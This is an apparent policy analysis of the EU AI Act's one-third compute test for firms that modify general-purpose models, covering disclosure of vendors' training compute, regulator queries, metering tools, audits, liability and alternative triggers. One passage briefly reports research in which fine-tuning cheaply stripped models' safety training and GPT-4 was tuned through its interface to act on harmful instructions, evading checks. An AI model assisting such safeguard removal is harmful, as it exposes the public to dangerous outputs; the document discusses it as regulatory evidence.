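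A safer approach is for the regulator to round every F up to the next 1, 2 or 5 times a power of ten before comparing it with the limit. However many questions customers asked, they could then learn only that the limit is between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25. But the regulator would answer "above" to a customer with an F of 6 × 10^24, although that is below the real limit. A published allowance rounded down in the same steps would tell customers exactly as much, so the regulator might as well check the vendor's rounded allowance once and let the vendor publish it.

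Alternatively, the regulator could lower the limit by a secret percentage between 0 and 20, chosen at random once for each model. A rival that asked unlimited questions would find only the lowered limit, which would leave B uncertain by a factor of 1.25. Honest customers would lose at most a fifth of their permitted training. The percentage has to stay the same for every question about a model, because a rival could average out random changes.

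Some firms also need to know which duties they have, and the answer can reveal much more. If a firm adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP to a model below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and learns that it has the full set of duties, the model's original training compute, B, must be between 7 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The firm then knows B to within a factor of 1.3 after asking a single honest question. The regulator can hardly avoid revealing this, since the firm has to know its duties to carry them out.

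### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office has had the legal means to obtain B since 2 August 2026. From that date the European Commission, acting through the Office, can request information and documents from model providers, get access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine a provider that ignores a request for information or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

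The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, headed "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, had found the Office's approach very cooperative until then. He infers from the requests that the Office now expects providers to have checked their models against the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. Both criteria use training compute, so the Office may already have B for some models or be close to getting it.

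The rules on how the Commission conducts evaluations and fining proceedings came into force on 10 August (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). When the Commission evaluates a model, it can ask for the weights, the source code and any access that the provider's own employees have (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, 2026). Since weights don't reveal the number of training tokens, the Office would do better to establish B from the vendor's compute records.

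It is less certain that the Office may request B merely to answer a customer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89*, the Office may take "the necessary actions" to monitor whether providers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. The Office could argue that it can't monitor a modifier without knowing whether the modifier is a provider, which depends on B. This argument seems sound for a firm near the limit, but weak for one obviously far below it.

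### Nowhere to ask

The European Commission has no public channel meant for fine-tuning firms to ask about their base models. The closest is a complaints channel that opened at the end of July, described in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A company that has built an AI system on someone else's model can use it to complain that the model's provider has broken its duties under the AI Act.

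The complaint channel isn't suited to obtaining B, because withholding B probably isn't a breach. The complainant must also explain why it qualifies as the provider of an AI system, and a firm that only retrains models and passes them on may be unable to do so. The Commission promises to examine complaints, but not to give the complainant information about the vendor.

Complaining also carries a commercial risk, because the complainant has to give its name. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the vendor can read the case file when defending itself, and that the Commission keeps personal data from the file for ten years after closing the case. A firm that depends on a vendor's fine-tuning service might reasonably prefer to guess the training compute rather than complain.

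The other channels are less relevant. The European Commission's AI Act complaints tool covers AI systems and excludes complaints about the duties of model providers. A whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports, but only from people with a professional connection to a provider. Providers use the EU SEND platform to submit their own documents, not to ask about other companies' models.

The AI Act Service Desk answers general questions, according to the European Commission. More specific questions can go to regulatory sandboxes, where national authorities supervise and advise on particular projects. However, the sandboxes are for AI systems, and national authorities see B only as an order of magnitude on the form that vendors fill in.

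A modifier that expects to become the provider of a systemic-risk model could contact the AI Office. The Commission encourages "close informal cooperation" with such providers during training, and an official might be willing to discuss the limit. But this cooperation concerns the firm's own model and doesn't entitle the firm to an answer about anyone else's. By asking, the firm also tells the regulator how much compute it has used, and if the regulator replies that this is above the limit, the firm can no longer say it didn't know.

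### How much confidentiality allows

Even if the AI Office wanted to answer, it almost certainly could not disclose B to a customer without the vendor's agreement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act must protect trade secrets and confidential business information they obtain in their work.

Whether the confidentiality rule also prevents a reply of "above" or "below" is debatable. A vendor could object that the reply is derived from its secret and narrows the range for B. The Commission could answer that the Act already requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which reveals something similar about each of them. That comparison is strong for replies that give only a broad range but weak for exact ones, because a rival could use exact replies to reconstruct the figure.

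The confidentiality rule must not "prevent or hinder effective enforcement". An analysis published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the rule is still unbalanced in practice, and proposes giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. Such access matters because the Office can't compare F with a figure it doesn't have.

The European Commission can already let a firm's advisers use a secret without giving it to the firm, but only in proceedings that may end in a fine. If the Commission believes that a modifier has ignored a provider's duties, it must first send the modifier its preliminary findings, and the modifier can then ask to see the file. The modifier gets copies with the business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the originals, under terms that forbid them to pass on the contents, although the Commission can withhold a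 document in exceptional cases.

If the vendor's compute records are in the file, those experts could compare F with B and argue that the firm was below the limit, but only after the Commission had provisionally decided against the firm. A similar arrangement would be more useful before the model's release, with an outside expert, bound to secrecy, seeing both figures and reporting the result. The Commission's rules do not provide for this, but a vendor and a customer could agree on it by contract.

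### Metering by the host

A company that runs a customer's fine-tuning job can measure F without asking anybody. AWS offers customers a free tool for this, the Fine-Tuning FLOPs Meter, which it describes in AWS's *Navigating EU AI Act requirements for LLM fine-tuning on Amazon SageMaker AI*. The customer adds one line to the job's settings. The tool then counts the tokens that the job processes and calculates:

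F = (4 × N_total + 2 × N_trainable) × tokens

N_total is the number of parameters in the model, and N_trainable is the number that the job adjusts. If the job adjusts all of them, the formula becomes the familiar 6 × P × D. Many firms adjust only a small share, which saves up to a third of the operations. The tool also calculates an upper limit from the chips' running time, assuming they run at full speed throughout.

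The AWS tool can't look up the original model's training compute (B), so the customer has to enter it. If the customer doesn't, the tool applies the lower default threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. AWS expects most customers to use the default because vendors rarely publish B. The Commission allows the default only for firms that can't estimate B, but the tool doesn't check whether the customer could.

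The limits in the code that AWS prints also differ from the Commission's:

| Base model | The Commission's limit | Limit in AWS's code |
|---|---|---|
| B unknown, ordinary class | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| B unknown, systemic-risk class | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| B known, 6 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| B known, 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| B known, 2.4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 |

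The small differences in the last two rows arise because AWS uses 30% instead of a third. In the second row, the tool is a hundred times too strict because the code has no setting for the model's class. AWS includes the higher default in its written instructions, but tells customers to use it even when they know B. Most of these errors make the results too cautious, which could lead a customer to limit its training unnecessarily.

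AWS's examples also contain mistakes in F. AWS puts full fine-tuning of a model with 3.21 billion parameters on a million tokens at about 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP, but its own formula gives 1.9 × 10^16, a thousand times less. The tool's sample report lists the same model with only 1.59 billion parameters, probably because the job loads it in a compressed format that the code doesn't allow for. That would make F about half what it should be. Neither mistake changes the result for such small jobs, but a firm near the limit should check a metered figure before accepting it.

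A host that is also the vendor has both numbers. Amazon could fill in B for its Nova models without showing it to the customer, and warn the customer when a job is about to pass the limit. But AWS's examples all use Meta's Llama models, and Amazon has no more access to B for those than its customers do.

If the vendor warns customers about the limit, it should do so at a rounded-down allowance and leave out the percentage used. A gauge showing that percentage would disclose B immediately. If it showed 0.08% after the seven-server Nova Lite job, which takes about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, the customer could work out that the limit was about 2 × 10^24 and B about 6 × 10^24. A warning exactly at the limit would also disclose B, though only after the customer had paid for enough training to reach it. If the vendor also offered a forecast before each job, the customer could find the limit for free by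 trying different job sizes, like the rival that questions the regulator.

A separate host could do the same if the vendor gave it B in confidence. Alibaba, for example, could tell AWS how much compute it used to train the Qwen models that AWS tunes for customers. But Alibaba would then be giving the figure to a competitor, since Amazon trains its own models.

None of this works for a firm that downloads the weights and trains on its own machines, because no host is involved and the vendor doesn't know about the training. A firm could also split the work between two hosts. If the limit is 2 × 10^24 and each host runs a job of 1.2 × 10^24, both would report that the customer was below the limit, although the total is 2.4 × 10^24. Only the firm can add the two figures. It could still go through the regulator, provided that the vendor knows B and is within the AI Office's reach.

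### Checking the figures

A go-between's findings are only as reliable as the figures it compares. Vendors could submit the kind of itemised account that Casper and colleagues propose, with separate entries for pre-training, reinforcement learning, generated data and inherited weights. A reader could then tell which counting rule the vendor used and whether the entries add up, but not whether the vendor left an entry out.

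To verify a vendor's compute account, an auditor would have to compare it with training logs, token counts and invoices. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers or staff with the provider, and whether the two have had contracts in at least the past 12 months. Experts who meet these conditions would also be suitable compute auditors, but their task under the Commission's rules is to evaluate the model, and they can learn little from access to a running model about how long the vendor trained it.

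Cloud companies have evidence of a vendor's compute use that doesn't come from the vendor. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies could act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks keep records and verify identities to prevent money laundering. Cloud companies already collect billing information and basic technical data on how customers use their machines. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to recognise a large training run and count the compute it used, without looking at the customer's code or data.

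Usage records are particularly useful for detecting a B that is too high, the error that would mislead customers into training too much. Suppose a vendor states that it used 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but records covering all its machines show only 6 million hours on H100 chips. Those chips could have performed at most 2.1 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit format, so the statement can't be true if the vendor used that format. It would be just about believable in 8-bit format, so the auditor also has to know which format the vendor used.

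| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Itemised account | The vendor's counting rule, and whether the entries add up | Whether an entry is missing |
| Audit of the vendor's records | Whether the account matches the logs and invoices | Whether the vendor withheld some records |
| Cloud usage records | Chip-hours, an upper limit on operations, and probably whether the work was training | Which model the work went into, and how much compute came with inherited weights |

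The limits in the last row matter because the EU's counting rules exclude abandoned experiments but count the training of the final model, and the two can look identical to a cloud company. Heim and colleagues note that checking more detailed properties, such as the type of training data, isn't possible today without access to the customer's code and data. They hope that "confidential computing", in which protected hardware runs a program without exposing its inputs, will eventually let customers prove such details. The same hardware could in principle take F and B from the two companies and output only "above" or "below", so no regulator or expert would have to see both.

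Records from a single cloud company are also incomplete if the vendor used several. Some vendors own their data centres. Heim and colleagues would include those vendors in the record-keeping, so that a developer couldn't avoid it by treating its computing as internal. But if Amazon trains Nova on AWS's machines, the usage records and the compute figure come from the same group, so the records aren't independent evidence.

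### Who answers for a wrong figure

A customer that relies on an overstated B can become a provider, with a provider's duties, without knowing it. According to the European Commission, the Act's rules on general-purpose models apply only to providers. A host that measured F wrongly therefore has no duties under those rules, and the modifier is responsible for the total.

The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted "intentionally or negligently". A modifier would have a good argument that it did neither if it had a written statement from its vendor, compared it with public estimates and found nothing odd, but not if it accepted a figure ten times higher than every outside estimate. Article 101 does not specifically protect firms that rely in good faith on someone else's figure. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement when setting a fine, and the Court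 of Justice can cancel or reduce it.

The European Commission's answers to common questions use the words "good faith" to refer to companies that signed its code of practice but couldn't carry out all of its commitments right away, so a customer with a wrong compute figure can't rely on them.

If a vendor gives the AI Office a misleading figure in reply to a formal request, the European Commission can fine the vendor for that alone. A customer given the same figure could probably do little more than claim damages, since the AI Act doesn't entitle customers to B. Customers therefore have a reason to prefer an answer from the regulator, even when the vendor is willing to answer them directly.

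A reply from the AI Office would also be safer to rely on. EU courts recognise a principle of legitimate expectations, which can protect someone who acted on precise assurances from an EU institution. A modifier that reported F accurately and was told "below" could invoke this principle if the vendor's figure later turned out to be wrong. It would not be protected if it had understated F, for instance because its metering tool counted only half the parameters.

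A modifier that relies on a vendor's statement should keep it, along with its own calculation of F, for as long as it offers the model and for at least five years afterwards. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and if an infringement continues, the five years start only when it ends. Each formal step in an investigation restarts the period, up to ten years in total, not counting time spent in court.

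## Legal tests that would not need the vendor's number

Disclosure duties, go-betweens and metering tools leave the legal test as it is and try to get the vendor's compute figure, or an answer based on it, to the modifier. Lawmakers could change the test instead. The case for making vendors disclose rests on three premises:

1. Compute shows which modifications matter.
2. A test based on compute has to compare the modifier's own compute, F, with the vendor's, B.
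3. A modifier can't find out B unless the vendor discloses it.

If all three premises hold, vendors should have to disclose B, or at least enough about it for a customer to apply the test. The third premise is false for a model like Kimi K2.5, whose vendor published its parameter and token counts, but it is close to true for most closed models. Critics focus more on the other two premises.

### Triggers a firm can check in its own records

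The second premise leaves out several other ways to identify large modifications. Williams and colleagues compare 15 criteria that a law could use to decide which modifiers to regulate, and they find a drawback in each. In their view, a good criterion tracks risk closely, is easy to measure and hard to game, and doesn't cover too many firms.

They describe the modifier's compute as relatively easy to measure, whether the law sets a fixed amount or a percentage of the original compute. That is true for a fixed amount, but a firm that doesn't know the original compute can't calculate a percentage of it. A spending test has the same problem if the law sets the threshold as a share of the vendor's costs.

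The table lists four triggers from their comparison, reworded to avoid B, and the exemption for open resources that some researchers on compute accounting favour. The illustrative cases don't come from their paper.

| Trigger | What the firm has to know | A case it handles well | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| F above a fixed line, such as 10^24 FLOP | F | A firm adds 3 × 10^24 to a closed model whose B is secret | A firm doubles the training of an 8-billion-parameter model, from 15 to 30 trillion tokens, using 7.2 × 10^23 |
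| Training data above a fixed amount | The size of its own dataset | A customer tunes a closed model through an interface and can't calculate F | A firm does a great deal of reinforcement learning on a small set of problems |
| Cumulative compute, leaving out open models | F, and whether the base model is open | A volunteer merges several downloaded models that have no training records | A firm adds 5 × 10^24 to Kimi K2.5, for a true total of about 1.1 × 10^25 |
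| Spending above a fixed amount | Its invoices | A customer pays a vendor $5 million for fine-tuning and never learns how many operations it bought | A firm removes a model's safeguards at little cost |
| Company size | Its revenue or headcount | A start-up that tunes a model for one client stays out of scope | A start-up of ten people makes a powerful model much more dangerous |

A fixed threshold for F is the most direct replacement for the one-third test, but somebody has to choose the number. Williams and colleagues suggest starting very high, for example at 10% of the compute threshold that brings base models into regulation. For the EU's systemic-risk rules, that would be 10^24 FLOP, or about $700,000 of computing at Heim and Koessler's rental prices. California's vetoed SB 1047 set its fine-tuning threshold 30 times higher, and the European Commission's 2025 draft set one about 300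 times lower. This spread suggests that nobody has good evidence about where the risk begins. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the link between a modifier's compute and large capability gains still needs testing.

The Commission rightly objects that a fixed threshold treats large and small models unequally, but how much this matters depends on the rule's purpose. If lawmakers want to find the firms that could make a very capable model more dangerous, they lose little by missing a drastic change to a small model, and may be right to include a modest change to a very large one. If they want every substantially new model to have its own documentation and copyright policy, the ratio is a better guide.

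Firms could also get around a fixed threshold by stopping just below it or splitting the work among successive modifiers, but they could get around the one-third test in the same ways.

The exemption for open models would remove B from the cumulative test in cases where a firm can often estimate B from published figures. Firms that build on closed models usually have more trouble estimating B, and they would still need it for the test. The exemption also wouldn't change the one-third test, so lawmakers would have to replace that test separately.

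A spending test would be practical because firms already keep invoices, but prices vary a lot. Under the Commission's assumptions, training with 10^24 FLOP takes about 560,000 H100 chip-hours, which cost around $700,000 at $1.25 an hour and $2.2 million at $4 an hour. With a limit of $1 million, two firms could do identical training and only the one paying the higher cloud rate would be in scope. A firm that owns its chips pays no hourly price, and lawmakers would also have to decide whether salaries and data purchases count.

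Company size has little to do with risk, as Williams and colleagues say, so it makes more sense to use it to exempt companies than to impose duties on them. A supermarket chain that tunes a small model to answer questions about opening hours shouldn't acquire duties because it has 50,000 employees. California's SB 53 uses revenue more sensibly, to decide which frontier model developers have additional duties.

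### Small modifications with large effects

A more basic objection is that compute doesn't show which modifications matter. If that's right, replacing a ratio with a fixed threshold solves the secrecy problem but still regulates the wrong firms.

The evidence is strongest for safeguards. Williams and colleagues' 2025 review cites experiments in which researchers undid a model's safety training at relatively low cost while largely preserving its abilities. In another experiment, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets accidentally weakened the safeguards, both in open models and in models that customers could tune only through an interface. Another group tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through its interface to act on harmful instructions, evading the checks meant to prevent this. All of these modifications would fall far below any compute limit discussed so far.

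Small modifications can also make a model more capable. One group cited in the review measured improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning a model to use a search engine, by estimating how much extra training compute would have raised benchmark scores by the same amount. Most of the techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many matched more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. A fivefold increase means adding four times B, which is 12 times the one-third limit, so a firm could apparently get that much benefit from a modification far below the limit.

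That comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because the gains were on particular benchmarks and some of the techniques involved no training. Pistillo and Villalobos plot test scores against compute for three families of fine-tuned models, two trained to follow instructions and one trained on mathematics. In all three, fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original compute and could make a large difference, particularly on narrow tasks. But they report the general view that fine-tuning mostly adjusts a model's general capabilities without adding much to them. If so, the one-third test may be a reasonable guide to changes in generality but a poor one to changes in risk.

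Most of these experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and reviewers in 2025 and 2026 have added more argument than measurement. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, warn that training compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models improve. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that gave the project support or input.) *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if extra inference, the computing a model does when people use it, keeps making models more capable, counting only training may stop being a reliable way to decide whom to regulate. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is optimal can usually replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A firm that improves a model this way has an F of zero.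 *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that neither the EU's AI Act nor the revoked American executive order attached any duty to inference compute.

There is less evidence of actual harm. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm caused by modified models "surprisingly scarce", though they note that it is hard to prove a modification caused a particular incident. Laboratory results show that modifications that use little compute can raise risk, but not how often they do so in practice.

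Someone who favours disclosure can accept most of this. Large modifications may still deserve attention even if some small ones do too, and a modifier would still need B to tell whether its own was large. But disclosing B would do nothing about modifications that use little compute. If a firm removed a model's safeguards and then learned B, it would only be more certain that the one-third test didn't apply to it.

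### Testing the finished model

A regulator worried about modifications that use little compute could look at what the modified model does. When he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked whether regulation should depend on cost and computation or "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

This kind of test needs access to the base model but not to its training records. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping a copy of the base model so that testers can run it and the modified model on the same inputs. If only the modified model gives dangerous answers, the modification probably caused them. A customer of a closed model could make this comparison through the vendor's interface without learning anything about B.

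Aviation regulators take a similar approach, according to Williams and colleagues. A company that wants to fit new wing tips to an approved aircraft has to show how the change affects the whole aircraft, not just that the wing tips are sound. Minor changes get less scrutiny, and a fundamental redesign may need approval as a new aircraft.

Williams and colleagues propose a version of this for AI. A modifier would have duties only if the base model was already regulated and the modifier either had knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reason to believe the risk might now be unacceptable. Such reasons would include a warning from the vendor and a large improvement on tasks used in high-risk fields. A large amount of compute would also count, but only as one sign among several. The modifier would then have to register and show either that its modification hadn't raised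 the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had taken steps to reduce that risk.

This proposal would cover a firm that deliberately removes a model's refusals to help with weapons, a case that no compute test covers. It might not cover a firm that weakens safeguards by accident and has no reason to suspect that it has. Evaluators can also miss abilities they didn't think to test for.

EU law already allows for some of this. Under the AI Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, benchmarks and indicators of capability should supplement the compute threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, which took 10^24 FLOP to train, under its power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP. But these rules classify models and don't determine whether a modifier has become a provider, which is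 the purpose of the one-third test.

The main objection to capability tests is that small firms can't afford them and can't predict the result. A firm can calculate F in advance, but it may not learn that it has legal duties it never budgeted for until it tests the finished model. The cost of an evaluation also doesn't shrink in proportion to the modification. If a proper evaluation cost $100,000, it would add less than 1% to the cost of a $13 million training run, but it would cost more than four times as much as a $23,000 run.

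Expertise is also scarce. Williams and colleagues worry that if many more companies must produce safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use), there may be too few specialists to write them, and regulators may check each one less carefully.

The law firm Cravath (2026) argues that a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. It accepts the need for a clear numerical threshold but warns lawmakers to choose the metric carefully. The proposal by Williams and colleagues is open to the criticism about uncertainty because a firm has to judge for itself whether it has "reason to believe" that its modification is risky. They acknowledge the difficulty but consider some flexibility necessary because the techniques change so quickly.

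Hacker and Holweg try to limit the burden by combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", in which a firm considers what its modification might lead to and whether it would create or worsen risks. They also propose simpler compliance for small firms, which would remain liable for harm. Scanning is cheaper than a full evaluation and can start before training, but it is less reliable because a firm under commercial pressure may not look hard for risks that would delay its product.

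I think cost is a convincing objection to testing every modified model, but a much weaker one to testing a few. Firms know whether they set out to remove safeguards, and they can disclose that for free. Without needing B, a law could first require that disclosure, then apply a fixed threshold on F, and require testing only from firms that set out to remove safeguards or exceeded the threshold.

### Leaving the duties with the vendor

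Lawmakers could also mostly exempt modifiers and make vendors responsible for what customers are likely to do with their models. The vendor already knows B, so the third premise would no longer matter. Williams and colleagues list possible duties for vendors, including not letting customers fine-tune with more than 10% of the original compute unless the vendor does additional checks.

Regulators have good reason to start with vendors, which are fewer and usually richer than their customers. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year, and few regulators could supervise so many directly. Vendors could also leave a safety margin for customers' later improvements by treating a model as somewhat more capable than their tests show.

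This works much better for closed models than for open ones, because a vendor can't control what happens to downloaded weights. Even with closed models, a vendor can't foresee every modification, and a customer may disguise a harmful one. Vendors might respond to strict duties by banning useful modifications or keeping customers' data for long periods to monitor them. A regulator with no power over modifiers also could not stop a firm from releasing a dangerous version of someone else's model.

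Williams and colleagues still expect duties on vendors to be necessary. They recommend starting with those duties and voluntary guidance, then adding targeted duties for modifiers if harm from modified models proves common enough. This approach seems reasonable for ordinary fine-tuning but is harder to justify when the modifier has done most of the training. For example, it is hard to hold Moonshot AI responsible for Composer 2's behaviour if, as Cursor says, Cursor's own training accounts for three quarters of the model's compute.

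### Whether enough firms are affected

Some might argue that lawmakers needn't change anything because so few modifiers come near the limit. When the AI Office proposed its first thresholds in 2025, it similarly assumed that no modification then in use would make a modifier subject to the duties for systemic-risk models, according to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons.

That assumption is now out of date. Cursor released Composer 2 eight months after the Commission adopted the one-third test and, by the company's own account, used nine times the limit. If Cursor started Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5 again and its stated share of 85% refers to operations, F was about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly double Composer 2's and more than 16 times the limit. That would also exceed SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuning, although the bill would not have applied because Kimi K2.5 is far below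 10^26 FLOP.

More companies can now try something similar by joining a vendor's pre-training through a service like Nova Forge or by doing a lot of reinforcement learning on another company's model.

But Cursor is one company, and its example doesn't show that secrecy is causing much trouble, because Moonshot had published enough for Cursor to estimate B. A disclosure duty would help firms that train a closed model heavily, or that start from an open one with no published token count. There are no good public figures on how many such firms exist. The number may well be small, though larger than the AI Office's assumption suggests, because a firm that can't estimate B may face the much lower default threshold.

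If few firms are affected, that is also a reason to prefer a modest reform. The Commission could change the one-third test without new legislation, since the test appears only in its non-binding guidelines. It could add a fixed threshold on F for firms that can't find out B, set it well above the present default for ordinary models, and see how many firms reach it.

### Raising the 10^25 line

Most of the political argument about compute has concerned a different number, the 10^25 FLOP above which the EU presumes systemic risk. In January 2025 the French government asked the Commission to update this threshold and the other criteria for classifying models before the rules began to apply that August. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) describes the request, based on a government document obtained by the news service MLex.

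By July, Germany was pushing for a higher threshold too, and both governments wanted to reduce the burden on local companies. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. They also wanted companies to be able to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief governments that September. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of EU law that it adopts itself, and it preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. Some in industry have asked for a threshold of 10^26.

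The case for a higher threshold is that the AI Act is supposed to single out the most advanced models, and the current threshold of 10^25 FLOP no longer does. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 models appeared to be above it at the end of 2024. In April 2026, Bertuzzi described the threshold in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* as based on technology from two and a half years earlier.

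Because training methods have improved, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today is probably more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2023. This is a reason to keep the threshold where it is, or even lower it, if systemic risk depends on what a model can do, but the threshold should rise if risk depends on how a model compares with the leading ones. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold, but its preamble also lists better algorithms as a reason to adjust it, without specifying a direction.

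The compute threshold is still 10^25 as of early December 2026. The Commission's scientific panel of independent experts, appointed in June, met on 23 November to plan its first work. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons-related risks and loss of control among the subjects discussed, but not the threshold. The panel might take it up later, because the AI Office invited members to suggest further topics.

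A higher line would reduce the number of systemic-risk models, but firms would still need B. Moving the line only changes which firms are uncertain, as the smaller and larger firms from the earlier example show:

| The firm's position | Total above 10^25? | Total above 10^26? | F more than a third of B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F is 3 × 10^24; B is between 6 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 | Unknown | No | Unknown |
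| F is 3 × 10^25; B is between 6 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the first firm would know that its model was below it. The second firm now knows that its model is above the threshold, but it would no longer be able to tell. Neither firm would learn whether it was a provider, because the one-third test doesn't involve the 10^25 threshold. The change would probably help more firms than it hurt, since far more companies can afford the first firm's training than the second's. But the companies left uncertain would be those modifying the largest models, for which the systemic-risk duties matter most.
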